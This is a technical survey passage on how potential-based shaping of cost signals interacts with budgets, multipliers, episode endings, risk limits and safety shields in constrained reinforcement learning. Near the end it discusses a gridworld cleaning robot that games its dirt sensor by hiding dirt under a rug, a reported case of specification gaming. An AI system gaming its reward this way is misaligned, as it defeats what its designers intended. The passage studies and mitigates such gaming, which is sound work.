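Algorithms with similar names differ in how they obtain the cost they compare with d. *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (2026) describes two of them, PPO-Lagrangian and TD3-Lagrangian. *Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning* (2026) describes FOCOPS, which makes actions more likely the higher their reward advantage and the lower their cost advantage. *SGPC* (2026) gives a general form for methods that learn from stored experience. The last column of the table assumes that the designer shapes only the cost that the critic learns from.

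| Method | Number compared with the limit | Shift in the limit |
|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | Mean cost of newly finished episodes | None |
| FOCOPS | Recent rate of violations | None |
| TD3-Lagrangian | Cost critic's estimate at start states | Average Φ over start states |
| General form in *SGPC* | Average Q_C over states and actions | Average Φ over the states in that average |

The first two rows hold only if the episode records contain the original cost. Shaping the cost inside the environment also changes the records, and PPO-Lagrangian then needs the budget shift. Adding the shaping term in the code that trains the critic is safer.

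The last row can require a shift other than E[Φ(s0)]. The formula in *SGPC* does not restrict the average to start states, and the policy step uses states from a buffer of stored experience. Suppose the multiplier step also uses states from this buffer, and the buffer holds three visits to s0 for every visit to the hazard state h, as it would at p = 1/3 if only these two states counted. With Φ(s0) = 2 and Φ(h) = 10, shaping lowers the average Q_C by 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 10 = 4. A shift of E[Φ(s0)] = 2 would correct only half of this.

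Wang and colleagues also use the budget in the policy step, computing the cost advantage from c_t − d, where c_t is the power used at step t and d is the budget for average power. They say this makes the advantage positive when the policy is over budget. In an infinite-horizon discounted setting, however, subtracting d at every step is the same as shaping with the constant potential d/(1 − γ). This potential cancels in Q_C − V_C, so the advantage doesn't depend on d once the critic has learned the shifted cost. The multiplier therefore has to enforce the budget, and it uses measured power averaged over the latest batch.

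### Penalties that grow with the excess

Some methods raise the price of cost as the policy moves further over the limit. A classical augmented Lagrangian adds a quadratic term to the ordinary one. For a constraint that the best policy meets exactly, the agent maximises

J_R − λ(J_C − d) − (ρ/2)(J_C − d)²,

where ρ > 0 sets the strength of the penalty. At λ = 4/9, the first two terms have the same total for every p in the running example. The quadratic term then selects the policy with 9p = 3, so this objective has the unique solution p = 1/3, which a fixed multiplier alone cannot single out. With the shaped cost and an unshifted limit, the selected policy has 9p − 2 = 3, which gives p = 5/9. The limit therefore has to move even though λ is fixed.

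Cheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?*, apply the penalty to individual actions. Their policy turns random noise into an action in small steps, and they add the quadratic term to make this process more stable. With [x]₊ for the larger of x and 0, and h here for their cost limit, an action's score is

Q_R − ([λ + ρ(Q_C − h)]₊² − λ²) / (2ρ).

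One more unit of cost lowers the score at a rate of [λ + ρ(Q_C − h)]₊. Shaping replaces Q_C with Q_C − Φ(s), so it lowers this rate by ρΦ(s) wherever the rate stays positive. The next table gives the scores in the running example at λ = 4/9, ρ = 0.1 and a limit of 3.

| Objective | Short route | Long route |
|---|---|---|
| Lagrangian, original cost | 7.33 | 7.33 |
| Lagrangian, shaped cost | 8.22 | 8.22 |
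| Augmented, original cost | 5.53 | 6.88 |
| Augmented, shaped cost | 7.42 | 6.99 |

Under the ordinary Lagrangian, shaping raises both scores equally and the tie remains. Under the augmented Lagrangian, shaping switches the agent's preference from the long route to the short one. Using the limit 3 − Φ(s) in each state s corrects this. A single shift by the average potential is not enough when Φ varies between states.

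The table also raises a doubt about a theorem in the same paper. Cheng and colleagues state that the quadratic term leaves the optimal policy unchanged at the optimal multiplier. But when λ is positive, an action scores the same under both objectives only if its Q_C equals the limit. Neither route meets this condition, and the augmented objective breaks a tie that the best policy depends on.

*Constrained Flow Policy Updates* (2026) uses a related penalty, which starts at a threshold below the limit whenever λ is positive. In the scores above, that threshold is 3 − (4/9)/0.1 = −1.44. Shaping lowers the long route's Q_C from 0 to −2, below the threshold, so small changes in cost no longer affect its score. The paper also converts an undiscounted episode budget into the units of its discounted critic before comparing the two. A designer who shapes the cost could subtract Φ(s) from the converted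 budget at that step.

### CPO's update as a shaped constraint

CPO, the algorithm in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, is a trust-region method, so it limits how much the policy can change in one update. It already uses a potential-shaped cost with a shifted budget, although the paper does not describe it that way.

The paper proves an identity for any function f of the state. Written for costs, it is

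J_C(π) = E[f(s0)] + (1/(1 − γ)) E[c + γf(s′) − f(s)],

where the second average is over the discounted distribution of states that π visits. The expression in brackets is the cost shaped with the potential f. The paper itself points out that this identity illustrates the 1999 theorem.

Now let f be V_C for the current policy π_k. The average shaped cost of an action is then its cost advantage, Q_C − V_C, and the average of f over start states is J_C(π_k). CPO constrains the next policy π by

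J_C(π_k) + (1/(1 − γ)) E[Q_C − V_C] ≤ d.

Moving J_C(π_k) to the right side of the constraint gives a limit of d − J_C(π_k) on the shaped total, which is the budget shift for Φ = V_C. CPO recomputes the potential and the shift at every update. The only approximation in this constraint is that CPO averages over the states the current policy visits, since it has no data from the next policy.

Suppose the current policy in the running example takes the short route with probability 0.2, at a cost of 1.8. The cost advantages are then +7.2 for the short route and −1.8 for the long one. If the next policy takes the short route with probability p, its constraint is 1.8 + 7.2p − 1.8(1 − p) ≤ 3, which simplifies to 9p ≤ 3. Without the initial 1.8, the constraint would limit only the increase in cost, so this update could raise the real cost to 4.8 and the next could raise it to 7.8.

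The choice of f also affects how well CPO can predict the cost of a new policy. Theorem 1 of the paper bounds the difference in cost between two policies for any f. The bound consists of an estimate based on the old policy's states and an error term proportional to the largest average shaped cost in any state under the new policy. With f = 0, the estimate for the running example is zero for any new p, because neither route has any cost on its first step. With the potentials of 2 and 10, the estimate is exactly nine times the change in p. These potentials also reduce the largest average shaped cost from 10 to 1 for a new policy with p = 1/3. Shaping makes the bound much tighter without changing any policy's real cost.

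If a designer adds another potential Φ before running CPO, the critic learns V_C − Φ and the cost advantages stay the same. The estimate of J_C(π_k) needs no shift if the algorithm computes it from the original costs, but it is too low by E[Φ(s0)] if the algorithm uses the shaped costs. CPO solves for a new multiplier at every update, so this error affects the next policy. In a method with a slowly changing multiplier, the effect builds up gradually.

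### Potentials that change during training

Designers often revise a potential as the agent learns, for instance by fitting it to the latest value estimates. Bahrpeyma restates a 2012 theorem by Devlin and Kudenko that covers this case for rewards. If Φ_t is the potential in use at step t, the shaping term is

γΦ_(t+1)(s_(t+1)) − Φ_t(s_t).

The terms for arriving in a state and leaving it use the same version of the potential, so they cancel as before. The potentials must be bounded over states and time, and the agent must know each one when it applies. For episodes that end, a final potential of zero is sufficient.

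The remaining term is −Φ_0(s_0), the negative of the start state's potential under the version in use when the run began. When the shaping is applied to costs, the correct limit therefore changes with every refit. If a refit raises Φ(s_0) in the running example from 2 to 2.5 and the limit stays at 1, the agent may incur a real cost of up to 3.5.

The mistake is worst when the potential Φ is the current policy's own V_C, which is a natural choice. The average of Φ over start states is then J_C(π), so the shaped total is J_C(π) − J_C(π) = 0 whatever the current policy is. If the multiplier update leaves the limit d unshifted, it compares 0 with d and lowers λ every time. Once λ reaches zero, the agent always takes the short route at a real cost of 9, while the shaped cost remains zero. Subtracting J_C(π) from the limit as well, as CPO does, corrects the comparison.

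Even a constant added to the potential matters. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* recommends adding one to reward potentials because it can speed up learning without changing which states the potential favours. Bahrpeyma cautions that the constant makes a difference wherever a value is compared with a fixed threshold. A cost limit is such a threshold, so in an endless run, adding 1 to a cost potential everywhere raises the allowed real cost by 1 unless the designer also lowers the limit.

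Methods that learn from stored experience can also mix shaped costs computed from different potentials, because each stored cost reflects the potential at the time of storage. Suppose the agent enters h when Φ(h) is 10, and the buffer records a shaped cost of 7. A refit then lowers Φ(h) to 8, and the buffer records a later departure from h with a shaped cost of 10 − 8 = 2. A critic that learns from both entries estimates the short route's cost as 7 + 0.9 × 2 = 8.8. The long route's entry is still −2, so the gap between the routes is 10.8 instead of 9. If the refit had raised Φ(h) to 12, the gap would be 7.2, and the critic would underestimate the danger. Shifting the limit cannot correct these errors, because they affect only one route.

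One remedy is to store the original cost and recompute both potentials with the current Φ whenever the critic uses a transition. The shaping terms then cancel correctly. Recomputing only the arrival state's potential would break the cancellation. The limit should also use the current Φ. However, every refit of Φ changes the values the critic is learning. Bahrpeyma found no controlled study comparing ways of storing shaped signals.

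*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) revises a reward potential throughout training and cites the 2012 theorem for its guarantee. According to Bahrpeyma, the method also recomputes the stored rewards, but it is unclear from the description how. If it recomputes both potentials, the agent faces a series of problems with fixed potentials, which is not the process the theorem describes. With reward shaping, every problem in that series still has the same optimal policies, but with cost shaping, that would be true only if the limit also changed from one problem to the next.

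### Shaping reward and cost together

A designer may shape the reward with one potential, Φ_R, and the cost with another, Φ_C. At a fixed λ, the combined signal is r − λc shaped with the single potential

Φ_R − λΦ_C.

When λ adapts, this potential changes with every multiplier update, even if Φ_R and Φ_C are fixed. A single critic trained on the combined signal then has to learn new values each time. It would have to do so even without shaping, because the weight on the original cost also changes.

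In the running example, the short route is worth 10 − 9λ before shaping and the long route 6. If λ rises from 0.4 to 0.5, the short route's value falls from 6.4 to 5.5 and the agent should switch to the long route. A single critic's estimate is still 6.4 at first, so the agent prefers the short route until the critic has relearned the value.

Separate critics avoid this delay. One estimates a reward of 10 for the short route, the other estimates a cost of 9, and the algorithm can immediately combine them using the new λ. Shmueli and Shperberg give this reason for estimating reward and cost separately in CA-MAMBA. The methods in *SGPC* and the controller of Wang and colleagues also use separate critics. When the critics are separate, neither potential depends on λ, and only Φ_C can require a shift in the limit.

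### Testing the shift

In the closest published experiment, Shmueli and Shperberg compare imagined and measured cost, changing only the multiplier's input. On the StarCraft battle 8m, the multiplier λ ended at 0.22 with imagined cost and 0.54 with measured cost. Runs within each group differed by only about 0.02, so the input clearly affected λ, though its effect on the final cost was uncertain.

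Nobody appears to have published the same comparison for a cost shaped with a potential. It would be simple to run. Every agent would train its cost critic on the same shaped cost, and only the number used by the multiplier would differ:

- measured cost with the limit d
- shaped cost with the limit d
- shaped cost with the limit d − E[Φ(s0)]

If training settles with the constraint active, the real discounted cost should be d in the first and third groups and d + E[Φ(s0)] in the second. Across repeat tests with start potentials of 5, 10 and 15, the second group's real cost should rise by 5 each time.

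The limit has to be one that the agents reach. In CA-MAMBA's HalfCheetah runs, for example, the limit was 25 and the final cost was 16.6, so loosening the limit by 5 might have had no visible effect. Those runs had a standard deviation of 2.0. With the same spread and three runs per group, a difference of 5 would be about three standard errors.

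## Finite episodes, undiscounted totals and limits on risk

The budget shift assumes that episodes never end and that later costs are discounted. But most episodes end at a goal, a crash or a time limit, and some benchmarks count late violations in full. Some constraints limit the cost of the worst episodes rather than the average. In each case the potential has to meet an extra condition. If it doesn't, there may be no budget for the shaped cost that reproduces the original constraint.

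### What shaping leaves behind when an episode stops

Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, worked out the effect of shaping on an episode that stops after N steps in a state s_N. The shaping terms cancel as in the 1999 theorem, except at the two ends. The last step adds γ^N Φ(s_N), and because the agent takes no action in s_N, no later step subtracts it. If U is the episode's original return, the shaped return is

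U + γ^N Φ(s_N) − Φ(s0).

The middle term shrinks to zero in an endless run but remains in an episode. Its value then depends on the agent's actions, which influence where the episode ends and how long it takes.

Grześ illustrates the danger with two goals. From a state with potential 0, the agent can enter a goal that pays 100 and has a potential of 10, or a goal that pays nothing and has a potential of 1,000. The shaped rewards are 100 + 10γ and 1,000γ, so the agent prefers the goal that pays nothing whenever γ is above about 0.1. End potentials can also mislead multiple agents. In a coordination game with payoffs of 10, 9 and −10, a large enough potential on the end state that pays −10 makes choosing it an equilibrium, meaning neither agent gains by switching alone.

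The remedy is to set Φ(s_N) to zero wherever an episode stops, so that the last step subtracts the potential the agent has built up. A state where one episode stops can keep its usual potential in episodes that pass through it. Grześ had earlier suggested dropping the shaping term from the last step, but this leaves γ^(N−1) Φ(s_(N−1)) behind and only moves the problem back one step. Bahrpeyma's general condition is that the remaining term must not depend on the agent's actions.

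This condition is still easy to overlook. *PhysEDA* (2026) shapes the reward of an electronic design agent that builds a layout step by step from an empty one. Its proof of invariance compares action sequences with the same start and the same final layout, so their end terms are equal. But the agent must choose the final layout, and the proof doesn't cover that choice unless the potential is zero, or at least constant, across all final layouts.

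### End potentials under a budget

Grześ doesn't discuss constraints, but the formula holds for any signal. Averaging it over episodes gives the expected shaped cost:

J_C′(π) = J_C(π) − E[Φ(s0)] + E[γ^N Φ(s_N)].

A designer can account for E[Φ(s0)] by shifting the limit, because this expectation is the same for every policy. The end term usually differs between policies, so no single shift can correct for it.

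Suppose a robot can take a risky route with an undiscounted cost of 10 or a safe route with a cost of 0. The safe route ends at a depot beside a dangerous machine. The designer has based the potential on distance to the machine, so the depot has a potential of 12, while the starting point and the end of the risky route have a potential of 0. Shaping leaves the risky route's total at 10 but raises the safe route's total to 12. A limit below 10 then allows neither route, a limit from 10 up to just below 12 allows only the risky one, and a limit of 12 or more allows both, so no limit allows only the safe route.

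Randomising between the routes doesn't help. If the robot takes the risky route with probability p, its expected real cost is 10p, so a budget of 3 requires p to be at most 0.3. Its expected shaped cost is 12 − 2p, so any limit on it sets a minimum for p instead of a maximum. A limit of 11.4, for example, requires p to be at least 0.3. Setting the depot's potential to zero when the episode stops there restores the totals of 10 for the risky route and 0 for the other.

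Without discounting, the end potentials don't have to be zero. Grześ uses the linear program over visit counts to show that they can share any constant value C. For a budget, the formula above then gives a limit of d + C − E[Φ(s0)]. Grześ's derivation leaves out −Φ(s0) because it treats the start state like any other state in the flow equations. This doesn't matter for a reward, since a constant can't change the best policy, but a designer who took the budget's shift from this derivation would set the limit wrong by Φ(s0).

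With discounting, a shared constant is not enough when episodes differ in length. At γ = 0.9 and C = 10, an episode that stops after two steps has an end term of 8.1, and one that stops after ten steps has an end term of 3.5. The agent could lower its shaped cost by 4.6 by taking ten steps instead of two.

### Time limits

*Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* applies the zero rule to episodes that training cuts off after a fixed number of steps, as Grześ does. Whether this is right for a cost critic depends on what happens to the cost after the cut-off.

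In some setups, the time limit ends the task. The Lagrangian baselines in *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* use a cost discount of 1, and their critics include no value after an episode ends, whether naturally or at a time limit. Shaping the cost in this setup would require a potential of zero at both kinds of ending.

In other cases, the task would continue past the time limit, which only divides training into episodes. The algorithm then adds the critic's estimate of the remaining cost. A critic that has learned from shaped costs estimates V_C(s_N) − Φ(s_N), so the last shaping term must keep Φ(s_N) to cancel the −Φ(s_N) in that estimate. Setting Φ(s_N) to zero would make the total too low by γ^N Φ(s_N).

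The difference is small for long discounted episodes. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, kept the potential at a time limit of 324 steps. They show that, with γ = 0.99, this changes the gap in return between any two policies by at most 2γ^324, or about 0.08, times the largest potential.

### A side effect of the zero rule

Setting the final potential to zero can encourage dangerous behaviour early in training, even though it protects the optimal policy. Khabibullaev and Dandekar trained agents to cross a small grid through the single opening in a line of lava. Stepping into lava ends the episode with no reward. Their potentials were minus the distance to the goal, scaled to −1 at the start. Because these values are negative and the final potential is zero, any step that ends the episode, including a step into lava, earns a positive shaping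 reward. With straight-line distance, an agent halfway to the goal earns about 0.5 for stepping into lava and at most about 0.12 for stepping towards the goal.

Over a whole episode, the discounted shaping rewards add up to the same amount whether the agent dies or reaches the goal, so entering lava is never the best choice. But an untrained agent has not learned this. The table gives the share of episodes that ended in lava during the first 500,000 training steps, with ten runs per condition. The agents could see only a small area of the grid around them.

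| Potential | Deaths, 7×7 view | Deaths, 5×5 view |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5% | 18.7% |
| Shortest path to the goal | 28.9% | 43.0% |
| Straight-line distance | 53.3% | 58.2% |

The shortest-path potential still made the agents learn faster overall, because it led them to the opening. Khabibullaev and Dandekar treat the death rates as exploratory, but the increase matches what they had derived beforehand. Invariance of the optimal policy is therefore a poor guide to how much harm an agent causes while it learns.

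The same can happen with a cost potential. Suppose a crash costs 1 and ends the episode, and the robot is in a state with a potential of 5. The crash has a shaped cost of 1 − 5 = −4. A careful step to a state with a potential of 4.5 has a shaped cost of 0.99 × 4.5 − 5, or about −0.5. The careful robot gets the rest of the reduction on later steps, so at first the crash looks less costly.

Keeping the potential at or below the cost of a crash prevents this. The shaped cost of a crash is then never negative, while the shaped cost of a step to an equal or lower non-negative potential is never positive. If a crash is the only source of cost, an accurate estimate of future cost meets this condition because the robot can crash only once. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* uses a similar rule for rewards. It sets terminal potentials to zero and keeps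 all others below 0.9, so reaching a goal worth 1 still earns a positive shaped reward.

### Discounted shaping under an undiscounted budget

Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019) introduced Safety Gym, the set of robot tasks used in many of the experiments above, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In their experiments, each step with an unsafe interaction has a cost of 1, and the limit applies to the expected undiscounted sum of costs over an episode, so a violation near the end counts as much as one at the start.

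The critics in such experiments often discount future cost anyway. *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), a later benchmark, uses a discount factor of 0.99 with a cost limit of 25. *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization* (2026) still applies that limit to all but one of its baselines, and its SAC-Lagrangian baseline updates the multiplier from the realised cost of episodes.

A designer who shapes the cost for a discounted critic would naturally use γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) with γ = 0.99. If the shaped cost also enters the undiscounted episode total, the terms no longer cancel. Over T steps, every potential between the two ends appears once with a factor of γ and once with a factor of −1, so the total changes by

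γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s0) − (1 − γ) Σ Φ(s_t), summed over t = 1 to T − 1.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar publish an equivalent formula for rewards. For costs, the last term lowers the shaped total for time spent in states with a high potential, which are the dangerous ones. Suppose an episode lasts 1,000 steps, and Φ is 1 near hazards and 0 elsewhere, including at the start and the end. If a robot moves next to a hazard on its first step and stays there, the last term subtracts 0.01 per step, or about 10 in total. With a limit of 25 on the shaped total, the robot can incur a real cost of about 35.

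Changing the limit can't fix this, because the amount that shaping subtracts from the total cost depends on the policy. Suppose one policy stays near hazards throughout and has a real cost of 30, while another avoids them and has a real cost of 22. Their shaped totals are about 20 and 22. A limit of 25 on the real cost allows only the second policy, but any limit on the shaped total that allows the second also allows the first.

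Even a slow approach to danger can lower the total. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* shows that the shaping term is negative whenever a positive potential rises by less than (1 − γ)/γ times its current value. At γ = 0.99 and Φ = 1, a step that raises the potential by less than about 0.01 therefore reduces the cost.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar measured such a distortion in their rewards. With a 5×5 view, three of their ten agents with the shortest-path potential never learned a task that had a wall instead of lava. In those runs, episodes that timed out had undiscounted totals of 2.51 to 2.77, while episodes that reached the goal had totals of 2.11 to 2.14. To test whether the drift was the cause, they added 1 to the potential, which reversed its sign. Two of ten agents still failed, so the drift alone does not explain the failures. But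 under a budget, a distorted total does direct harm, because the multiplier update compares it with the limit.

The simplest remedy is to compute the episode total from the original cost and shape only the critic's training signal. Alternatively, the designer can keep the discounted term for the critic and use Φ(s′) − Φ(s) in the total, which changes the total by Φ(s_T) − Φ(s0). This undiscounted term also suits a budget on the long-run average cost per step. The difference between the end potentials is bounded, so its effect on the average goes to zero as the number of steps grows, and the budget needs no adjustment. The discounted term would lower the average by (1 − γ) times the average potential of the states the policy visits.

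The critic's lower bound may also need to change. *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization* prevents its cost critic from going below zero, because an earlier version fell to about −800 when the possible range was 0 to 100. Zero is a sensible floor for ordinary costs, but shaping lowers Q_C by Φ(s), so the floor should be −Φ(s). In the running example, the shaped Q_C is 7 for the short route and −2 for the long one, so a floor of zero would reduce the gap between them from 9 to 7.

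### Were Quint and colleagues' results affected?

Quint and colleagues shaped the cost in Safety Gym with a discounted potential difference. Their formal definition of the constraint allows a discounted total, in which all the potentials would cancel except those of the first and last states. But they took their training settings from Ray and colleagues and used a limit of 25.

They do not specify which cost the multiplier used, so it is unclear whether the drift loosened their limit. If the multiplier used the original cost, the drift did not affect the limit. If it used the undiscounted sum of shaped costs, time near violations reduced the agents' total. The potential never exceeds 1, so over 1,000 steps the reduction is at most about 10β, where β is the weight on the shaping term, which they also leave unspecified.

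A typical refund would be smaller. If 25 violations are spread at random over 1,000 steps, then at any step the next one is on average about 40 steps away. The paper's formula gives a potential of about 1/2 throughout, and the refund is about 5β. With β = 1, an agent that appeared to be at its limit would commit about five more violations than intended, or slightly more because the extra violations raise the potential. This excess would show up in the paper's violation counts, which don't include refunds.

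### Unequal discounts in general

The drift is one case of a general mismatch. Let the total discount costs by γ_c, and let the shaping term be γ_sΦ(s′) − Φ(s). Over T steps, shaping changes the total by

γ_c^(T−1) γ_s Φ(s_T) − Φ(s0) + (γ_s − γ_c) Σ γ_c^(t−1) Φ(s_t),

again summed over t = 1 to T − 1. Setting γ_c = 1 gives the formula for an undiscounted budget. If the two discounts are equal, the sum disappears and Grześ's formula remains.

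Small differences in the discount can matter over long episodes. *SafeDreamer* reports that the cost discount strongly affected its Sauté baselines and that 0.999 worked better in Safety-Gymnasium. It also used a cost limit of 2 instead of the usual 25. Suppose a designer added a shaping term with a discount of 0.99 to a cost with a discount of 0.999. If a robot spent 1,000 steps in states with a potential of 1, the mismatch would lower its total discounted cost by about 5.7, nearly three times the limit of 2.

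If the potential is never negative and is zero at every start state, a shaping discount γ_s above the cost discount γ_c can only add cost, so the one-sided guarantee for deliberately added costs applies. Under these conditions, using Φ(s′) − Φ(s) with a discounted cost errs on the side of caution, while using a discounted shaping term with an undiscounted budget loosens the limit.

### Limits on the worst episodes

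An average budget allows a few episodes with very high costs if the others have low costs. Ray and colleagues mention two stricter kinds of limit. A chance constraint limits the probability that an episode's total cost reaches a certain level. A limit on conditional value at risk (CVaR) caps the average cost of the worst episodes, such as the worst 10%.

Shaping can preserve an average budget and still break both of these. Suppose each episode begins in one of two equally likely start states and ends with a potential of zero.

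| Start state | Original cost | Potential | Shaped cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| B | 0 | −3 | 3 |

The potentials average zero, so the mean cost is 3 before and after shaping, and a budget on the mean cost needs no adjustment. But the probability of a cost above 5 falls from one half to zero, and the average cost of the worst half of episodes falls from 6 to 3. Changing the threshold can't recover the original risk, because both shaped totals are 3.

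Shaping hides more of this risk when the potential predicts the cost of each start more accurately. Here Φ(s0) equals the expected cost from s0 minus the overall mean, so shaping removes the whole difference between the starts. An inaccurate potential can also add risk that is absent from the real costs. If both starts had a real cost of 3, the same potentials would produce shaped costs of 0 and 6.

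A k-initial potential, which has the same value k in every start state, avoids the problem because it lowers every run's total by exactly k. A chance constraint therefore stays equivalent if the designer lowers the cost threshold by k and keeps the permitted probability the same. A CVaR constraint also stays equivalent if the designer lowers its limit by k.

In the running example, suppose the discounted cost may exceed 8 in at most 20% of runs. The short route costs 9, so the agent may take it with probability at most 0.2. Shaping with Φ(s0) = 2 reduces the route's cost to 7. If the threshold stays at 8, no run exceeds it and the agent always takes the short route. Lowering the threshold to 6 restores the limit of 0.2.

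The earlier converse for potentials that are zero at the start extends to any k. Apart from changes to unreachable transitions, k-initial shaping is the only way to shift every run's discounted total by the same amount. This follows from a theorem by Skalse and colleagues on noisy comparisons between runs, which depend only on differences in return.

A designer who wants different potentials for different starts can add Φ(s0) back to each episode's total before checking the limit, which recovers the original totals of 6 and 0 in the example above. For a budget on average cost, the term added by the end potential only needs to have the same average under every policy. Such a term can still shift cost from bad episodes to good ones, so only an end term that is the same in every episode is sure to preserve the tail of the cost distribution.

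### A cleaning robot with 40 steps

*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) applies the 1999 theorem to short episodes. A simulated robot has 40 steps to clean four dirty cells in a 5-by-5 grid. It should carry the dirt to a bin, one unit at a time, but it can also hide dirt under a rug. A simple sensor counts the cells that don't look dirty, so the robot can improve its score by covering dirt or picking it up, even if the dirt never reaches the bin.

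Osei trained one agent on the change in the sensor's score plus a shaping term. A second agent received the same reward minus 2 for each unit of cost. The agent incurs one unit of cost for covering dirt and one for still carrying dirt at the last step. The multiplier of 2 is fixed and the potential shapes only the reward, so there is no budget to shift.

| Final policy | Sensor score | Units delivered | Covering actions |
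|---|---|---|---|
| Without penalty | 23 | 0 | 2 |
| With penalty | 23 | 2 | 0 |

The penalised agent stopped hiding dirt, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of the penalty, because this agent also trained for 800 episodes instead of 500 and half of each training batch came from demonstrations of honest delivery. The table shows one run of each final policy on a single fixed map.

Osei proves that the total gain in sensor score equals the number of units delivered plus the total cost, and checks this on both agents. For the penalised agent, the gain of 3 consists of two deliveries and a cost of 1. Since this agent covered nothing, it must have ended the episode holding a unit of dirt, although the paper describes the policy as free of abandonment. The figures for the other agent are inconsistent. The map starts with 20 cells that count as clean, so a final score of 23 means a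 gain of 3, but the check uses a gain of 2.

The potential is minus the distance to the robot's current objective, multiplied by 0.2 in training. Osei writes that shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged "for any choice of" potential. In a 40-step episode, this is true only if the end term, γ^40 times the final potential, doesn't depend on the agent's actions. The paper does not mention setting the final potential to zero. At its discount factor of 0.95, γ^40 is about 0.13, so stopping 8 steps farther from the objective lowers the discounted return by about 0.21. That is more than a unit of sensor score adds in any of the last nine steps. The end term probably does little harm here because it rewards stopping near dirt or the bin, but the guarantee is only approximate.

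Discounting also weakens the penalty for abandoned dirt, which applies only at the last step. Picking up a unit n steps before the end gives an immediate reward of 1 and, if the robot never delivers it, a discounted penalty of 2 × 0.95^n. Ignoring shaping, the reward exceeds the penalty once n is 14 or more. Delivering the unit would be better still, but a robot that can't find the bin can still increase its discounted return by picking up dirt. This might explain the abandoned unit, though a single run can't establish that.

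Osei proposes replacing the fixed penalty with a hard cap on the total cost of each episode. By the identity, a cap of K would guarantee that the number of units delivered is at least the gain in sensor score minus K. This guarantee depends on counting the original costs without discounting. Suppose a designer shaped this cost with a potential of 1 while the robot carries dirt and 0 otherwise, including at the end. If the robot picked up dirt on its first step and never delivered it, shaping would lower its total cost by 0.05 × 39 = 1.95. Under a cap of 1 on the shaped total, it could then abandon that unit and cover another, for an original cost of 2.

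## When shaped cost estimates decide which actions are allowed

Besides limiting total cost, some agents check each action before they take it. They use a shield, a rule that blocks or replaces an action when the cost critic's estimate for it is too high. If the critic learned from a shaped cost, its estimate is

Q_C′(s, a) = Q_C(s, a) − Φ(s).

Shaping doesn't change how the actions in a state rank by estimated cost, so a shield that switches to the action with the lowest estimate still picks the same one. But the shield decides whether to switch by comparing a cost estimate with a limit, and shaping can change the result.

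### A fixed threshold is loosest near danger

Suppose a shield allows an action if its predicted future cost is at most δ. With a shaped critic, the test Q_C′ ≤ δ amounts to

Q_C ≤ δ + Φ(s).

The shield therefore allows the most real cost near danger, where Φ is highest. In the running example, with potentials of 2 at s0 and 10 in the hazard state h, a threshold of 3 allows a real cost of 5 at s0 and 13 in h. Leaving h has a real cost of 10, which is over the threshold, but the shaped critic's estimate is 0. If h also had an emergency exit with a cost of 1, a shield with the original critic would allow only that exit. With the shaped critic, the estimates would be 0 and −9, so the shield would allow both.

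A more accurate potential doesn't help, because if Φ(s) equals the policy's true future cost V_C(s), the shaped value is zero in every state and Q_C′ is the cost advantage. The advantage is ideal for comparing actions, but it doesn't measure how dangerous the state is.

The designer can correct the test by adding Φ(s) back to the estimate. As with the augmented Lagrangian, shifting the limit by a single constant would not be enough.

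### Charging a running budget

Recent shields compare the estimate with the budget that remains. If b_t is the budget at step t and the agent incurs a cost of c_t, the next budget is

b_(t+1) = (b_t − c_t)/γ.

The division by γ is needed because the critic discounts future cost from the current step, not from the start of the run.

Now suppose the designer charges the shaped cost to the budget and starts it at d − Φ(s0). The running budget is then always b_t − Φ(s_t). This is true at the start, and if it is true at step t, the next value is

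[b_t − Φ(s_t) − c_t − γΦ(s_(t+1)) + Φ(s_t)]/γ = b_(t+1) − Φ(s_(t+1)).

The shaped critic's estimate is lower by the same potential, so comparing it with the budget gives the same result as before. The next table shows the margin (the budget minus the estimate) after the agent enters h with a limit of 3.

| Cost charged | Starting budget | Critic | Budget in h | Estimate in h | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
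| Original | 3 | Original | 3.33 | 10 | −6.67 |
| Shaped | 1 | Shaped | −6.67 | 0 | −6.67 |
| Shaped | 3 | Shaped | −4.44 | 0 | −4.44 |
| Original | 3 | Shaped | 3.33 | 0 | +3.33 |

The last row, an original budget with a shaped critic, is the dangerous combination. A designer can easily create it by shaping only the critic's training signal, which is the safer choice for a Lagrangian method.

The starting budget must subtract the potential of the run's actual starting state, Φ(s0). Subtracting the average, E[Φ(s0)], would make the test too loose in runs that start with above-average potential and too strict in runs that start with below-average potential.

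The rule also fails if a shield checks only that the budget is at or above zero. For a shaped budget, this check becomes b_t ≥ Φ(s_t). An agent with 4 units left in a state with a potential of 5 would appear to have overspent, even if the real danger there is small. A negative potential can hide overspending, so an agent 2 units over budget in a state with a potential of −3 would appear to have 1 unit left. The check is right only where Φ is zero, for example at the end of an episode with a final potential of zero.

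Clipping at zero also breaks the rule. Suppose Φ(s0) is 4, so the shaped budget starts at −1 and the long route has a shaped estimate of −4. The margin is 3, the correct value. If the critic cannot output negative values, the estimate becomes 0 and the margin becomes −1, so the shield blocks a route that has zero cost. Clipping the budget instead is more dangerous. In h, it would raise the shaped budget from −6.67 to 0, and the shield would then allow the agent to leave h, an action with an estimate of 0 that the unclipped budget would block.

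None of this comes from the papers on shields, and nobody appears to have tested their methods with a shaped critic. The effect of shaping on each method would depend on how the method updates the budget and uses the margin.

### Budgets that follow the critic

Brahmanage and Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Hard Constraints*, train a policy from a fixed dataset. They learn Q_C*(s, a), the lowest expected future cost that any policy could achieve after action a in state s. The policy may then take only actions for which Q_C* is at most the remaining budget. Since Q_C* does not depend on the reward, training needs no multiplier.

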